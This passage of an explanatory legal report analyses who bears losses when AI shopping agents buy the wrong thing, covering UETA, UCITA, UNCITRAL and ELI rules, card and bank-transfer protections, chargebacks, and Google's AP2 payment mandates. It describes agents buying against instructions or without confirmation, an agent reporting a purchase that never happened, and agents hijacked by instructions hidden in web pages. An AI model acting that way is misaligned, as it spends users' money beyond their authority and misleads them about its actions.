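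Two other parts of section 10 can still help the user. The first, section 10(1), applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. Suppose a café owner and a wholesaler agree that the wholesaler will call to confirm any order above 50 units. The owner's agent orders 100 by mistake, and the wholesaler ships them without calling. If the owner followed the procedure and the call would have caught the mistake, the owner can cancel. This rule covers errors by machines as well as people, so it suits AI agents better than section 10(2) does. But shoppers seldom have such an agreement with a shop.

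Under Section 10(3), every other error is governed by general law, including the law of mistake, and by the parties' contract. The parties cannot contract out of this rule (Section 10(4)). Under UETA, most users whose agents buy the wrong thing must therefore rely on the common law, where much depends on whether the shop knew or should have known of the mistake.

### UCITA: closer rules for fewer sales

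The same conference produced a second statute in 1999, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA. It applies to agreements to create, modify, transfer or license computer information, such as software and access to databases. It does not cover a grocery purchase just because the buyer ordered by computer. If a sale combines goods and software, UCITA generally covers only the software.

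Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). It began as a proposed part of the Uniform Commercial Code, the shared state law on sales and other commercial dealings, but the American Law Institute, which helps maintain that code, withdrew its support. Consumer groups, libraries and many state attorneys general then opposed the act because they thought it favored software companies over their customers. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to shield their residents from it. In 2003, the conference that drafted UCITA stopped promoting it.

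UCITA is still worth reading because it addresses electronic agents more directly than UETA does. Under section 107(d), as enacted in the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000), a person who selects an electronic agent to make an agreement is bound by its operations, even if nobody reviewed them.

UCITA's rule sounds harsher than UETA's, but its wording gives users two arguments. A user who chose an agent only to search for software could say they had not selected it for making agreements. If that agent hands the job to another company's agent, the user could say they had selected only the first. A seller would reply that choosing a general-purpose agent means accepting whatever it does, and that general agency law still applies because section 116 of UCITA preserves it where the act does not displace it.

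Section 213 in the Code of Virginia also requires a party relying on an electronic message, such as a seller who wants to hold someone to it, to prove whose it was.

Under section 206 of UCITA, the operations of two electronic agents can form a contract, but a court may grant "appropriate relief" if those operations resulted from fraud, electronic mistake or something similar. UCITA does not define an electronic mistake, so judges have considerable discretion. The fraud ground could help a user whose agent followed instructions that a seller had hidden in a web page to make visiting agents buy more.

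Section 214 gives consumers another defense. A consumer is not bound by an unintended message caused by an "electronic error", which is an error in a message the consumer created with an information processing system when there was no reasonable way to detect and correct or avoid it. To use the defense, the consumer must promptly report the error, return or destroy the copies as required, and not have used them. A contract cannot remove this defense.

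Unlike section 10(2) of UETA, section 214 of UCITA doesn't require the consumer to have been dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It covers errors a consumer makes using an information processing system, meaning any electronic system for creating or sending information, and an AI agent fits that description well. A consumer could therefore argue that they created the mistaken order using their own agent, which gave them no chance to catch the error. The seller would answer that the agent created the message and that section 107(d) binds the consumer to it. The consumer's argument is plausible, and much stronger than the same argument under UETA.

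UCITA, as enacted in the Code of Virginia, also lets an electronic agent agree to terms only after it has had an opportunity to review them. It has that opportunity only if the terms appear in a form to which a "reasonably configured electronic agent" could react. In 2000 few programs could make sense of a page of legal prose, but an AI agent can read one in moments, so sellers should now find this test much easier to meet.

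Better software also affects which terms buyers can add to a deal. Under section 206, a term that a person adds while dealing with an electronic agent does not count if the person had reason to know that the agent could not react to it. Typing "only if I can return it within 60 days" into the address box of an old order form would have had no effect. A sales chatbot can answer such a request, so its owner can no longer rely on this rule to ignore the request.

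### An order for 100 instead of 10

Suppose a shopper wants 10 items at $5 each, but the order goes through for 100, for a total of $500. This example has four versions. The shopper types the extra zero in the first two, and the shopper's own AI agent adds it without asking for approval in the last two. Each pair includes an order for mugs, to test UETA, and an order for computer game licenses that the shopper wants for relatives, to test UCITA. The parties have not agreed on any security procedure.

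| Who orders, and who takes the order | Mugs under UETA | Game licenses under UCITA |
|---|---|---|
| A person emails a human seller | Section 10(2) does not apply, so the shopper must rely on the law of mistake | Section 214 does not apply, because people handle both sides, so the shopper must rely on the law of mistake |
| A person orders from the seller's software | The shopper can cancel if the software gave no chance to catch the error and the shopper meets the other conditions | The order does not bind the consumer if there was no reasonable way to catch the error and the consumer meets the other conditions |
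| An AI agent emails a human seller | The order is the shopper's act. On the narrow reading, only the law of mistake can help | Section 107(d) binds the shopper, but section 214 may excuse a consumer |
| An AI agent orders from the seller's software | The two programs can form a contract. On the narrow reading, only the law of mistake can help | The two programs can form a contract, but a court may grant relief for electronic mistake, and section 214 may excuse a consumer |

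Under UETA, a shopper who types the extra zero on a site with no confirmation screen can send the mugs back, but a shopper whose agent types it on the same site probably cannot. This difference is the best practical argument for the broad reading, because the shop did the same thing in both cases and was no worse off for dealing with software.

Still, the difference will seldom decide a dispute. If the site shows a review page, neither shopper can use section 10(2). A shopper who drinks from one of the mugs also loses the right to cancel, because that counts as using the goods.

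In the last two versions of the example, UCITA gives the shopper more ways to avoid the contract, but it applies only to software and similar products, and only in Virginia and Maryland. A person who buys mugs through an AI agent in Richmond is instead covered by the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), whose section on errors has the same limits as the uniform text.

### The United Nations rule on unexpected actions

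In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to enact if they wish. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different results from the same input.

According to UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the text, earlier commission texts were written for programs run by the parties or someone acting for them. The new law also covers parties who use a system that another company operates and that they have little control over. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. The guide lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its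 settings and who benefited from the action. Other law governs any claim the user has against the provider.

Under Article 8, the counterparty may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The outcome for the mugs would depend mostly on the seller. A gift shop that normally sells one or two mugs per customer might be expected to notice an order for 100 going to a small apartment, while a wholesaler would see nothing odd. The shop that sold the $28 shirt, which a user had told an agent not to buy, would have no reason to suspect a mistake, so the user would have to pay. Article 8 therefore helps with extreme errors, such as trades at hundreds of times the market price, but does little about small ones.

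The first condition may also become harder to meet. Stern and Greenwood ask whether the risk that agents ignore instructions is so well known that customers accept it by using an agent. If so, a user could hardly call a wrong order unexpected. The guide gives users some protection because it directs courts to consider the particular action in its circumstances and recognizes that a user may not understand technical information about the system. A user can know that agents make mistakes without expecting one to order 100 mugs. But a provider's plain warning that its agent sometimes orders the wrong quantity could count against the user.

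The parties can also exclude article 8 by agreement, which they cannot do with section 10(2) of UETA. That is reasonable for two trading firms that have negotiated how to handle errors. It is less reasonable for a shopper, because the shop can put the exclusion in its standard terms and the shopper's agent may accept them without telling the shopper. Unless consumer law prevents this, the shopper could lose protection against the agent's mistakes.

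Some participants in the drafting thought even this limited exception was unnecessary and feared that it would interfere with national contract law, so UNCITRAL let countries adopt the rule on attribution without the exception.

### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute, a nonprofit that proposes improvements to European law, has gone further for consumers. On April 15, 2025, its members adopted non-binding model rules on "digital assistants", its term for consumers' AI agents (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

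The European Law Institute's model rules separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from the contract the assistant helps the consumer make with a business. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes the main provisions. Article 6 addresses the kind of missing confirmation that cost Fowler $31.43. It requires suppliers to let the consumer confirm a deal or object to it, or else opt out entirely. Other articles address conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners the suppliers know to be problematic.

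Under article 22, a digital assistant's action may not count as the consumer's if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Under UNCITRAL's article 7, by contrast, an unexpected result alone does not stop an action from being attributed to the user. If an order for 100 mugs is not attributable to the consumer, the consumer is not bound by it and the trader loses the sale through no fault of its own.

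Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this point at the webinar and questioned whether the rules were fair to traders. She also thought that some liability provisions might discourage innovation by burdening suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the added legal certainty but had a similar worry about rigid obligations. Tang's concern about traders is the more serious of the two. The supplier can usually prevent the error more easily than the trader can, so a rule that frees the consumer should also let the trader recover its loss from the supplier. The institute's rules do include a part on suppliers' liability to third parties.

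The European Union has not yet decided whether to legislate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate the United Nations model law into EU law or rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms, with an outside study due in 2026. Meanwhile, the European Law Institute is drafting model contract terms with UNCITRAL in a project that runs until March 2027 (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). Companies can adopt such terms without waiting for legislation, so shops and providers may have rules on agents' mistakes before most countries have passed any.

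## Can a consumer get the money back from the bank or card issuer?

A customer who wants a card payment reversed can complain to the bank that issued the card, and federal rules require the bank to investigate within set deadlines. The customer doesn't have to persuade the shop or a judge that the contract was defective. For small losses, this complaint is usually the only remedy worth the effort. How well it works for someone whose AI agent bought the wrong thing depends on how the agent paid.

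In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains both and publishes official interpretations of them. Neither regulation mentions AI agents.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer.

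A consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers depends on how quickly they report the problem. Under the federal regulation *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. A consumer who takes longer owes at most $500. If an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days, if the bank shows that a timely report would have prevented it.

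These caps give consumers little protection against small losses. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* gives the example of a thief who takes $35 with a stolen debit card. Even if the victim reports the theft promptly, the bank can leave them with the whole loss because it is under $50. The same would apply if a thief spent $31.43 on eggs, unless the bank or card network promised more than the law requires.

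The U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* requires the bank to prove either that the consumer authorized the transfer or that the conditions for charging the consumer are met. The consumer's carelessness does not raise the caps on their liability, according to the CFPB's FAQs, and a contract cannot waive these rights.

However, the $50 and $500 caps do not protect a consumer who gives someone a card or code and authority to make transfers. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority. The comment's examples are a family member and a co-worker. If a mother lends her son a debit card to buy a $30 shirt and he buys a $300 jacket instead, she must pay for the jacket.

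When an agent simply disobeys, the user probably loses, even if the user argues that the exception cannot apply because software is not a person. A transaction is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer started it. If the agent is merely the user's instrument, which is how the Restatement of Agency and UETA treat such programs, the user started the transfer. If the provider counts as the person who started it, the exception applies because the user gave the provider the card details.

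What the agent buys can also count against the user. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's note *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that a consumer must show that they received no benefit from the transaction. The firm also asks whether a consumer could claim to have been tricked into sharing payment details with an AI that then bought 260 of something. That argument would require deception by the provider, so an ordinary malfunction would not be enough.

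The exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the other person may no longer make transfers. Disconnecting an agent in its own app doesn't notify the bank, so a user who no longer trusts an agent should both disconnect it and tell the bank.

A consumer can report an error by phone or in writing, and the bank cannot require them to contact the shop first. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* explains that a bank that cannot finish its investigation in 10 business days may take up to 45 calendar days if it credits the account in the meantime. For most debit card purchases, the 45-day limit is extended to 90 days. The bank may withhold up to $50 of the credit if it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorized.

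### Credit cards

Regulation Z sets a single $50 cap on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorized use as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. State law determines whether authority existed, so the rules on agents and principals matter here too. An agent that places an ordinary order from the user's own shopping account probably has at least apparent authority.

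A comment to Regulation Z also makes the cardholder liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds their authority, but only if the cardholder had authorized that person to make credit transactions. A user who told an agent to find a shirt and not to buy it gave no such authority. The issuer would then have to rely on apparent authority, which is a weak argument if the order reached the shop marked "search only". The user has a worse argument with a debit card, because Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorized if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized.

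A cardholder who shows that an online purchase was unauthorized will often owe nothing, not even $50. According to the CFPB's comments, an issuer cannot charge the cardholder when someone without authority orders online using only the card number and other details printed on the card.

The issuer also has the burden of proof here, under the statute reproduced by OpenJurist, a legal database. It can compare the purchase with the cardholder's past shopping and check where the goods went. These checks work well for detecting theft, because thieves send goods to unfamiliar addresses. But an agent usually orders from the user's account to the user's home, so its mistakes look like the user's own purchases.

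Credit card users have a separate right to dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or did not receive as agreed. The examples in the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* include the wrong quantity, late delivery and goods different from those agreed on. The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Until then, the cardholder does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report it as overdue.

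This right helps when the shop makes a mistake, but less when the agent does, because "as agreed" refers to the deal with the shop. If an agent orders a green shirt instead of a blue one and a green shirt arrives, the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. Refusing the parcel might help, but the CFPB's example of a refusal involves goods that did not comply with the contract.

The cardholder may also raise with the issuer most claims and defenses they have against the shop. These could include a mistake that lets them cancel under UETA or the shop's refusal to honor its own returns policy, but not tort claims. The cardholder must first try to settle with the shop, can withhold only what they still owe on the purchase, and generally must have spent more than $50. The purchase must have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of home, and state law decides where an internet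 purchase takes place. Fowler's eggs would not have qualified because they cost too little.

### Business payments and stablecoins

Companies have weaker rights than consumers. The law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code or a callback. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorized it.

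Article 4A makes an exception for a customer who proves that the fraudster did not get in through the customer's own staff or systems. A company whose AI agent held the payment codes would struggle to prove that, because the agent was part of its systems.

Small firms have more protection when they pay by credit card, because the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use also covers business cards. An issuer and an organization can agree to different liability terms only if at least 10 of the organization's employees have cards from that issuer. But only consumers have the right to dispute charges for goods and to raise claims against the shop.

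Payments in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar, have the least protection. They do not pass through a card network, and normally nobody in the transaction has the power or the duty to reverse them. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed to interpret Regulation E as covering some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for retail banks, warns that agents looking for low prices may choose such payment methods because they avoid card fees. A user could save a little on each purchase and discover the missing protection only when something went wrong.

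### How a chargeback works

Regulations E and Z govern what the bank owes its customer. The bank then usually tries to recover the money through a chargeback, which is the card network's procedure for taking a payment back from the merchant's side. Visa, Mastercard and the other networks write their own chargeback rules.

Suppose an agent buys a user $200 boots in size 9 instead of size 10, and the shop refuses to take them back. If the user complains to the card issuer, the procedure depends on whether the complaint is "I didn't buy this" or "this isn't what I ordered."

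The issuer then chooses a reason code, which identifies the type of dispute for the merchant. Visa uses 10.4 for fraud in purchases made without the physical card and 13.3 for goods that do not match their description. Mastercard's nearest codes are 4837 and 4853. No traditional code fits a dispute in which software ordered the wrong thing and an honest shop filled the order correctly.

Next, the issuer may provisionally credit the user's account. Regulation E requires this for debit cards if the investigation runs past 10 business days. Credit card users can withhold payment, and many issuers credit the account anyway. Meanwhile, the issuer takes the $200 back through the network from the acquirer, the bank that handles the merchant's card payments. The acquirer takes it from the merchant and normally charges a fee.

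The merchant has a few weeks to accept the loss or contest it. The boot shop would send the order for size 9, the delivery record and evidence that the order came from the user's account. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* raises the question of how a merchant can prove authorization when an agent made the payment. Until there is an accepted way to do so, the law firm expects merchants to block agents with the tools they already use against bots. A merchant has a stronger case if it can show what the user had allowed, not only that software clicked the button.

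If the reply convinces the issuer, the issuer can reverse the provisional credit and charge the user again. Otherwise, it can continue the dispute, and the two banks can ask the network to decide in arbitration. The loser typically pays several hundred dollars in fees, so it wouldn't make sense for either bank to arbitrate over $200 boots or $31 of eggs.

If the shop replies to the boots dispute, it will probably win and the user will pay. If it doesn't reply, the shop will pay. In a fraud case, the loss usually falls on the merchant, or on the acquirer if the merchant has disappeared. The loss can shift to the issuer if 3-D Secure, the card networks' online security system, was used to check the cardholder's identity during the purchase. The agent's provider bears no loss in this process unless it was also the seller or had agreed by contract to cover the merchant.

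Once the period for resolving a credit card dispute ends, the issuer cannot use new evidence to take back a credit. Network rules cannot reduce the rights in Regulation E. For example, some networks have required complaints within 60 days of the transaction, but the federal period starts only when the bank sends the statement.

### What the card networks promise

The big card networks all go further than federal law by promising that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorized transactions. This "zero liability" removes the $50 and $500 shares, subject to conditions. But it does not change which transactions count as unauthorized, so it leaves a user who gave an agent a card and got the wrong boots in the same position.

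Visa and Mastercard have recently issued rules or guidance on purchases by agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users order through AI agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard can tie a particular agent to a consumer's account through a digital token, which lets the bank and the merchant see that an agent is paying. Such records, including signed mandates, could make it easier to prove what the user had allowed.

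These rules may prevent many bad purchases. A provider that complies with them can probably avoid network fines, but Goodwin notes that customers can still sue it for breaking its contract or exceeding their instructions. As Goodwin describes them, the rules do not guarantee users a refund when an agent goes wrong.

American Express does make such a promise. CardRates, a consumer finance site, reported that the company was taking steps to protect users from charges caused by an agent's purchasing error. The Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* describes errors that agents could make when they buy without approval, such as choosing the wrong item, size, color or merchant. In November 2026 Kiplinger reported that American Express was the only card company offering this protection. The boots would be an obvious case for the protection, but its value will depend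 on how the company decides whether the agent or the user made the mistake.

### The eggs and a hijacked agent

A bank could easily refuse to refund the eggs, because Fowler had given Operator access to his saved cards and the shop received an ordinary order. OpenAI admitted a mistake, but that doesn't make the payment unauthorized under the banking rules.

The case is harder when a criminal hijacks the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare laptop prices without buying anything, but the agent follows instructions a criminal has hidden in a web page and pays $900 to a fake shop that never ships a laptop. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, reported that a group of global banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

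Regulation E protects consumers against hackers, even if the consumer had shared account details with a legitimate company. In one of the CFPB's examples, a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet. The payment is unauthorized even though the consumer chose to put a debit card in the wallet. The user of the hijacked agent can argue that the agent is like the wallet, because a criminal used it to spend the user's money.

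The bank can argue that the case is more like an ordinary scam. When a con artist tricks a consumer into sending money, the transfer does not count as unauthorized because the consumer started it. If the agent is the user's instrument, fooling the agent is arguably the same as fooling the user. The wallet comparison seems better, since the user never decided to pay anyone. But the criminal did not break into the user's phone or account, as the hackers in the CFPB's examples did, and a court could decide the case on that difference.

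| How the agent paid | $31.43 for eggs, without the expected confirmation | $900 to a fake shop, by a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | The user pays, because the agent exceeded the access the user gave it | If the payment is unauthorized, the user owes little or nothing after a prompt report. If not, the user can still ask for a chargeback because nothing arrived |
| Credit card | The user probably pays, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered and the sum is too small for claims against the issuer | The user should get the money back, either because the use was unauthorized or because nothing arrived |
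| Bank transfer | The user pays, and there is no card network to offer more | The user owes little or nothing if the transfer is unauthorized, but may lose all $900 if it is not |
| Stablecoin | The user pays unless the shop or provider offers a refund | The user probably loses all $900 |

In the case of the hijacked agent, a credit card is the safest way to pay. The user could dispute the charge because the laptop never arrived, even if they were found to have authorized the payment. With a bank transfer, whether the user recovers the $900 may depend entirely on who is found to have started the payment. With a debit card, the right to a refund for missing goods comes mainly from the card network's rules.

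The table applies only when money has moved. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes an industry panel where the publication's editor-in-chief, Chana Schoenberger, imagined an agent that reports buying a plane ticket when no ticket exists. If the agent made no payment, the bank has nothing to reverse. The traveler would have to seek the cost of a missed trip from the provider.

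### Is the law settled?

Goodwin considers the question of liability between user and bank "largely settled". In its view, a user who gives payment credentials to a third party, whether human or AI, is responsible for the resulting transactions unless the bank had notice that the permission had ended or broke its own security procedures. It argues that the harder disputes will be between users and the companies that run the agents.

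The Consumer Bankers Association disagrees. In a paper based on a 2025 symposium of banks, technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates, the association says it is "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent buy things gives the agent authority under Regulation Z. It raises similar doubts about whether a consumer who connects an agent has handed over an "access device" under Regulation E, and about agents that criminals have compromised. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's global head of merchant services, likewise told Payments Dive that the rules "are not fully formed yet."

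The association's doubts are notable because its members would benefit from a clear rule that customers must pay. But it also has reasons to want the question discussed, since it expects customers to turn to their banks when agents fail and suggests private network rules that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks.

Goodwin is probably right about an agent that has permission to buy and buys the wrong thing. The comments on family members and co-workers fit that case closely, and a court would need a good reason to treat a consumer whose software made the mistake more generously than one whose son was careless. The association is right about hijacked agents and agents that were told only to search, because the comments fit those cases badly.

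Neither view explains why the loss should stay with the user. At a conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The advantage is that the company that can fix the software would pay. But providers would also be liable to users who misremember or lie about what they asked for, so providers would need good records.

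The card networks could put the idea into practice without new legislation. They already shift losses between issuers, acquirers and merchants, and Visa has a list of providers from its registration rule. A chargeback for agent error could shift the loss to the registered provider, if the provider's contract with the network allowed it.

Pizzolato's *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (2026) reported that Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services, wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows. Representative Bill Foster has worried about whether the law is ready for an agent's payment that goes "off the rails", according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate federal changes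 are unlikely.

Consumer advocates hold that AI changes none of a consumer's rights. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* states that existing consumer protection laws apply in full to AI, and adds nine principles for judging whether a financial product works for the consumer. But those laws would not help the user with the wrong boots, because they include the exception for shared cards. The advocates' more useful argument is about who can prevent losses. Carla Sanchez-Adams of the National Consumer Law Center made this argument to a House subcommittee in *Fraud in Focus* (2025), which described payment systems, telecommunication companies and social media companies as important in enabling or preventing fraud. The same reasoning applies to the providers of agents.

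### When regret looks like a dispute

Merchants worry about the opposite problem, in which the agent followed instructions and the customer wants a refund anyway. Goodwin calls this buyer's remorse "dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". A customer who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to claim that the goods were not accepted or not delivered as agreed. If the issuer agrees, the merchant usually bears the loss, and too many chargebacks can lead to penalties or the loss of its card processing.

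The payments industry calls a false claim by a real cardholder "friendly fraud". Nacha, which runs the main American network for bank transfers, raised the possibility in its conference session *Agentic Commerce Is Here* that agents would increase friendly fraud, returns and disputes. Chargebacks911's *I Didn't Buy That, My AI Did* makes a similar prediction, though the company sells dispute-handling services and would gain from more disputes.

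A customer who simply regrets a purchase has a weak case if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. But filing a dispute takes a few minutes, and a merchant may decide that a $40 order isn't worth defending. Merchants also have trouble telling an agent's honest mistake from regret, because they can't see whether the user asked for size 9 and changed their mind or asked for size 10 and got the wrong boots.

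Goodwin advises merchants to show their terms clearly, ideally to the user before the agent completes the purchase. It also suggests that large merchants use contracts to make the agent's provider cover disputes over authorization. Small shops seldom have the bargaining power to do this, so the cost of unclear instructions may fall most heavily on them.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

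Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, unless they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent.

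Neither law expressly addresses people who exceed their authority, as the American comments do. A user who allowed purchases up to £30 can therefore argue that they never consented to one for £90. The bank would reply that the user consented by connecting the agent, or broke the card's terms by giving the agent their login details.

Banks must also usually check two proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to the amount and the payee. This would often stop an agent from buying something without asking. But small payments can be exempt, and merchants can collect later payments under an earlier agreement. Agents that don't ask before each purchase will probably rely on these exemptions or on a single approval given in advance.

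A customer who authorized a payment through a merchant without fixing its exact amount can ask the bank for a refund within eight weeks if the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. Legislators had charges like hotel and car rental bills in mind, but the wording could cover an agent that spends far more than its user usually does. The right concerns only the amount, so it would not help a customer whose agent bought boots in the wrong size at the normal price.

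Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive and the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a consumer who buys goods online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent, the user or nobody made a mistake. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, while the customer normally pays to send the goods back. Since June 19, 2026, EU rules have also required online traders to provide a simple electronic way to withdraw from a purchase.

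American law has no general right like this for online purchases. Where one exists, customers have less need to dispute a charge because they regret the purchase, and shops can plan for returns instead of chargebacks. The European right does not cover goods that spoil quickly, which probably includes eggs, or goods made to the customer's specifications. It also excludes most bookings for a fixed date, such as hotel rooms and concert tickets, so a European user whose agent books the wrong weekend can lose as much money as an American one.

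Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974 adds a claim against the credit card issuer. If an item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, the issuer is jointly liable with the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation. If an agent buys a £700 laptop that turns out to be faulty, the user can claim from the issuer even if the shop has gone bankrupt. If the laptop works but the agent chose the wrong model, the shop hasn't broken the contract and section 75 doesn't help. The claim also depends on a link between the cardholder, the issuer and the seller. A provider that takes the user's payment and then buys from the shop itself could break that link.

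British law may also be more generous than American law to a consumer whose hijacked agent sends a bank transfer. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The American argument over whether a hijacked agent is more like a hacked wallet or an ordinary scam would matter less in Britain, because the victim could have a claim either way. But the rule was designed for deceived people, and a bank could object that the criminal deceived only the software.

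The UK government could use the Treasury's 2026 work on agentic payments to decide such points before courts do. Perhaps the most important is whether a user who approves an agent once, at setup, has consented to everything it later buys.

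## How can anyone prove what the agent was allowed to do?

The rules on authority, mistake and unauthorized payments often depend on what the user told the agent, which the shop and the bank usually don't know. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, then challenges the charge when the agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

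A shop may not know what limits a user has set for an agent, partly because of how people connect agents to shops. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app access without sharing a password. The app receives a token and presents it whenever it acts. A user may have approved that access weeks earlier, so the token still works on a day when they ask the agent only to search for a shirt. If the agent buys one anyway, the shop sees a valid token and ships the shirt, while the user's instruction stays with the agent's provider.

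Matching the records afterward is also hard. The shop may recognize the provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may list the customer under another label. Luitel thinks a reliable chain of evidence needs five things: a record tying the account and the agent to the task, limits for that task, a link through the whole transaction, a check before each action, and records in which later changes can be detected. For the shirt, the limits might allow 15 minutes of searching but no purchase and no transfer of buying power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started.

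### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, supplies several of these pieces. It is a set of technical rules that any company can adopt. It relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the record.

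The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the user's digital wallet, to the company that processes the shop's payments and sometimes to the card network. Both contain the same code, computed from the shop's order, so an investigator can tell that they belong together.

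When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs the order. The agent then drafts the checkout and payment mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", an approval screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The screen shows the details, confirms the user's identity (for example, by fingerprint), and signs the mandates if the user agrees. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for that purchase. The shop compares the checkout mandate with its order and takes the payment. The shop and its processor then return signed receipts.

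A user can also leave before the agent has found anything, for example after telling it to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The user then approves limits instead of a specific order. AP2 calls these approved limits an open mandate, which names the agent that may use it. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and sends both mandates. The shop checks the order against the limits on goods, and the wallet checks the payment against the limits on spending. If the shop can't tell whether the order fits the limits, it can ask for the user to come back and approve it.

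AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits a user can set, including the shops, the exact products and quantities, the amount, the cards, the dates and the number of repeat purchases. The sample mandates expire after an hour. The documentation assumes that nobody can reliably stop criminals from hiding instructions in web pages, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. Under AP2, the hijacked agent that paid $900 for a nonexistent laptop could still have chosen badly, but it could not have exceeded the user's limits if everyone had run the checks.

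Someone handling a dispute would put the mandates and receipts together, check the signatures and recompute the codes. They could then read what the shop offered and at what price, which limits the user approved, and whether the shop and the processor accepted the mandates. They could not read the conversation between the user and the agent. AP2 also has no rule on who bears a loss. Its stated aim is to give the card networks evidence to decide that.

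The signature is not always the user's own. In one version, an outside organization, such as the user's bank, issues a credential, and the approval screen uses it to sign. In the other, the agent's provider signs after obtaining the user's consent. The second is easier to set up but is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider, because the provider would itself be vouching for the consent it relies on.

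### What Mastercard and Visa add

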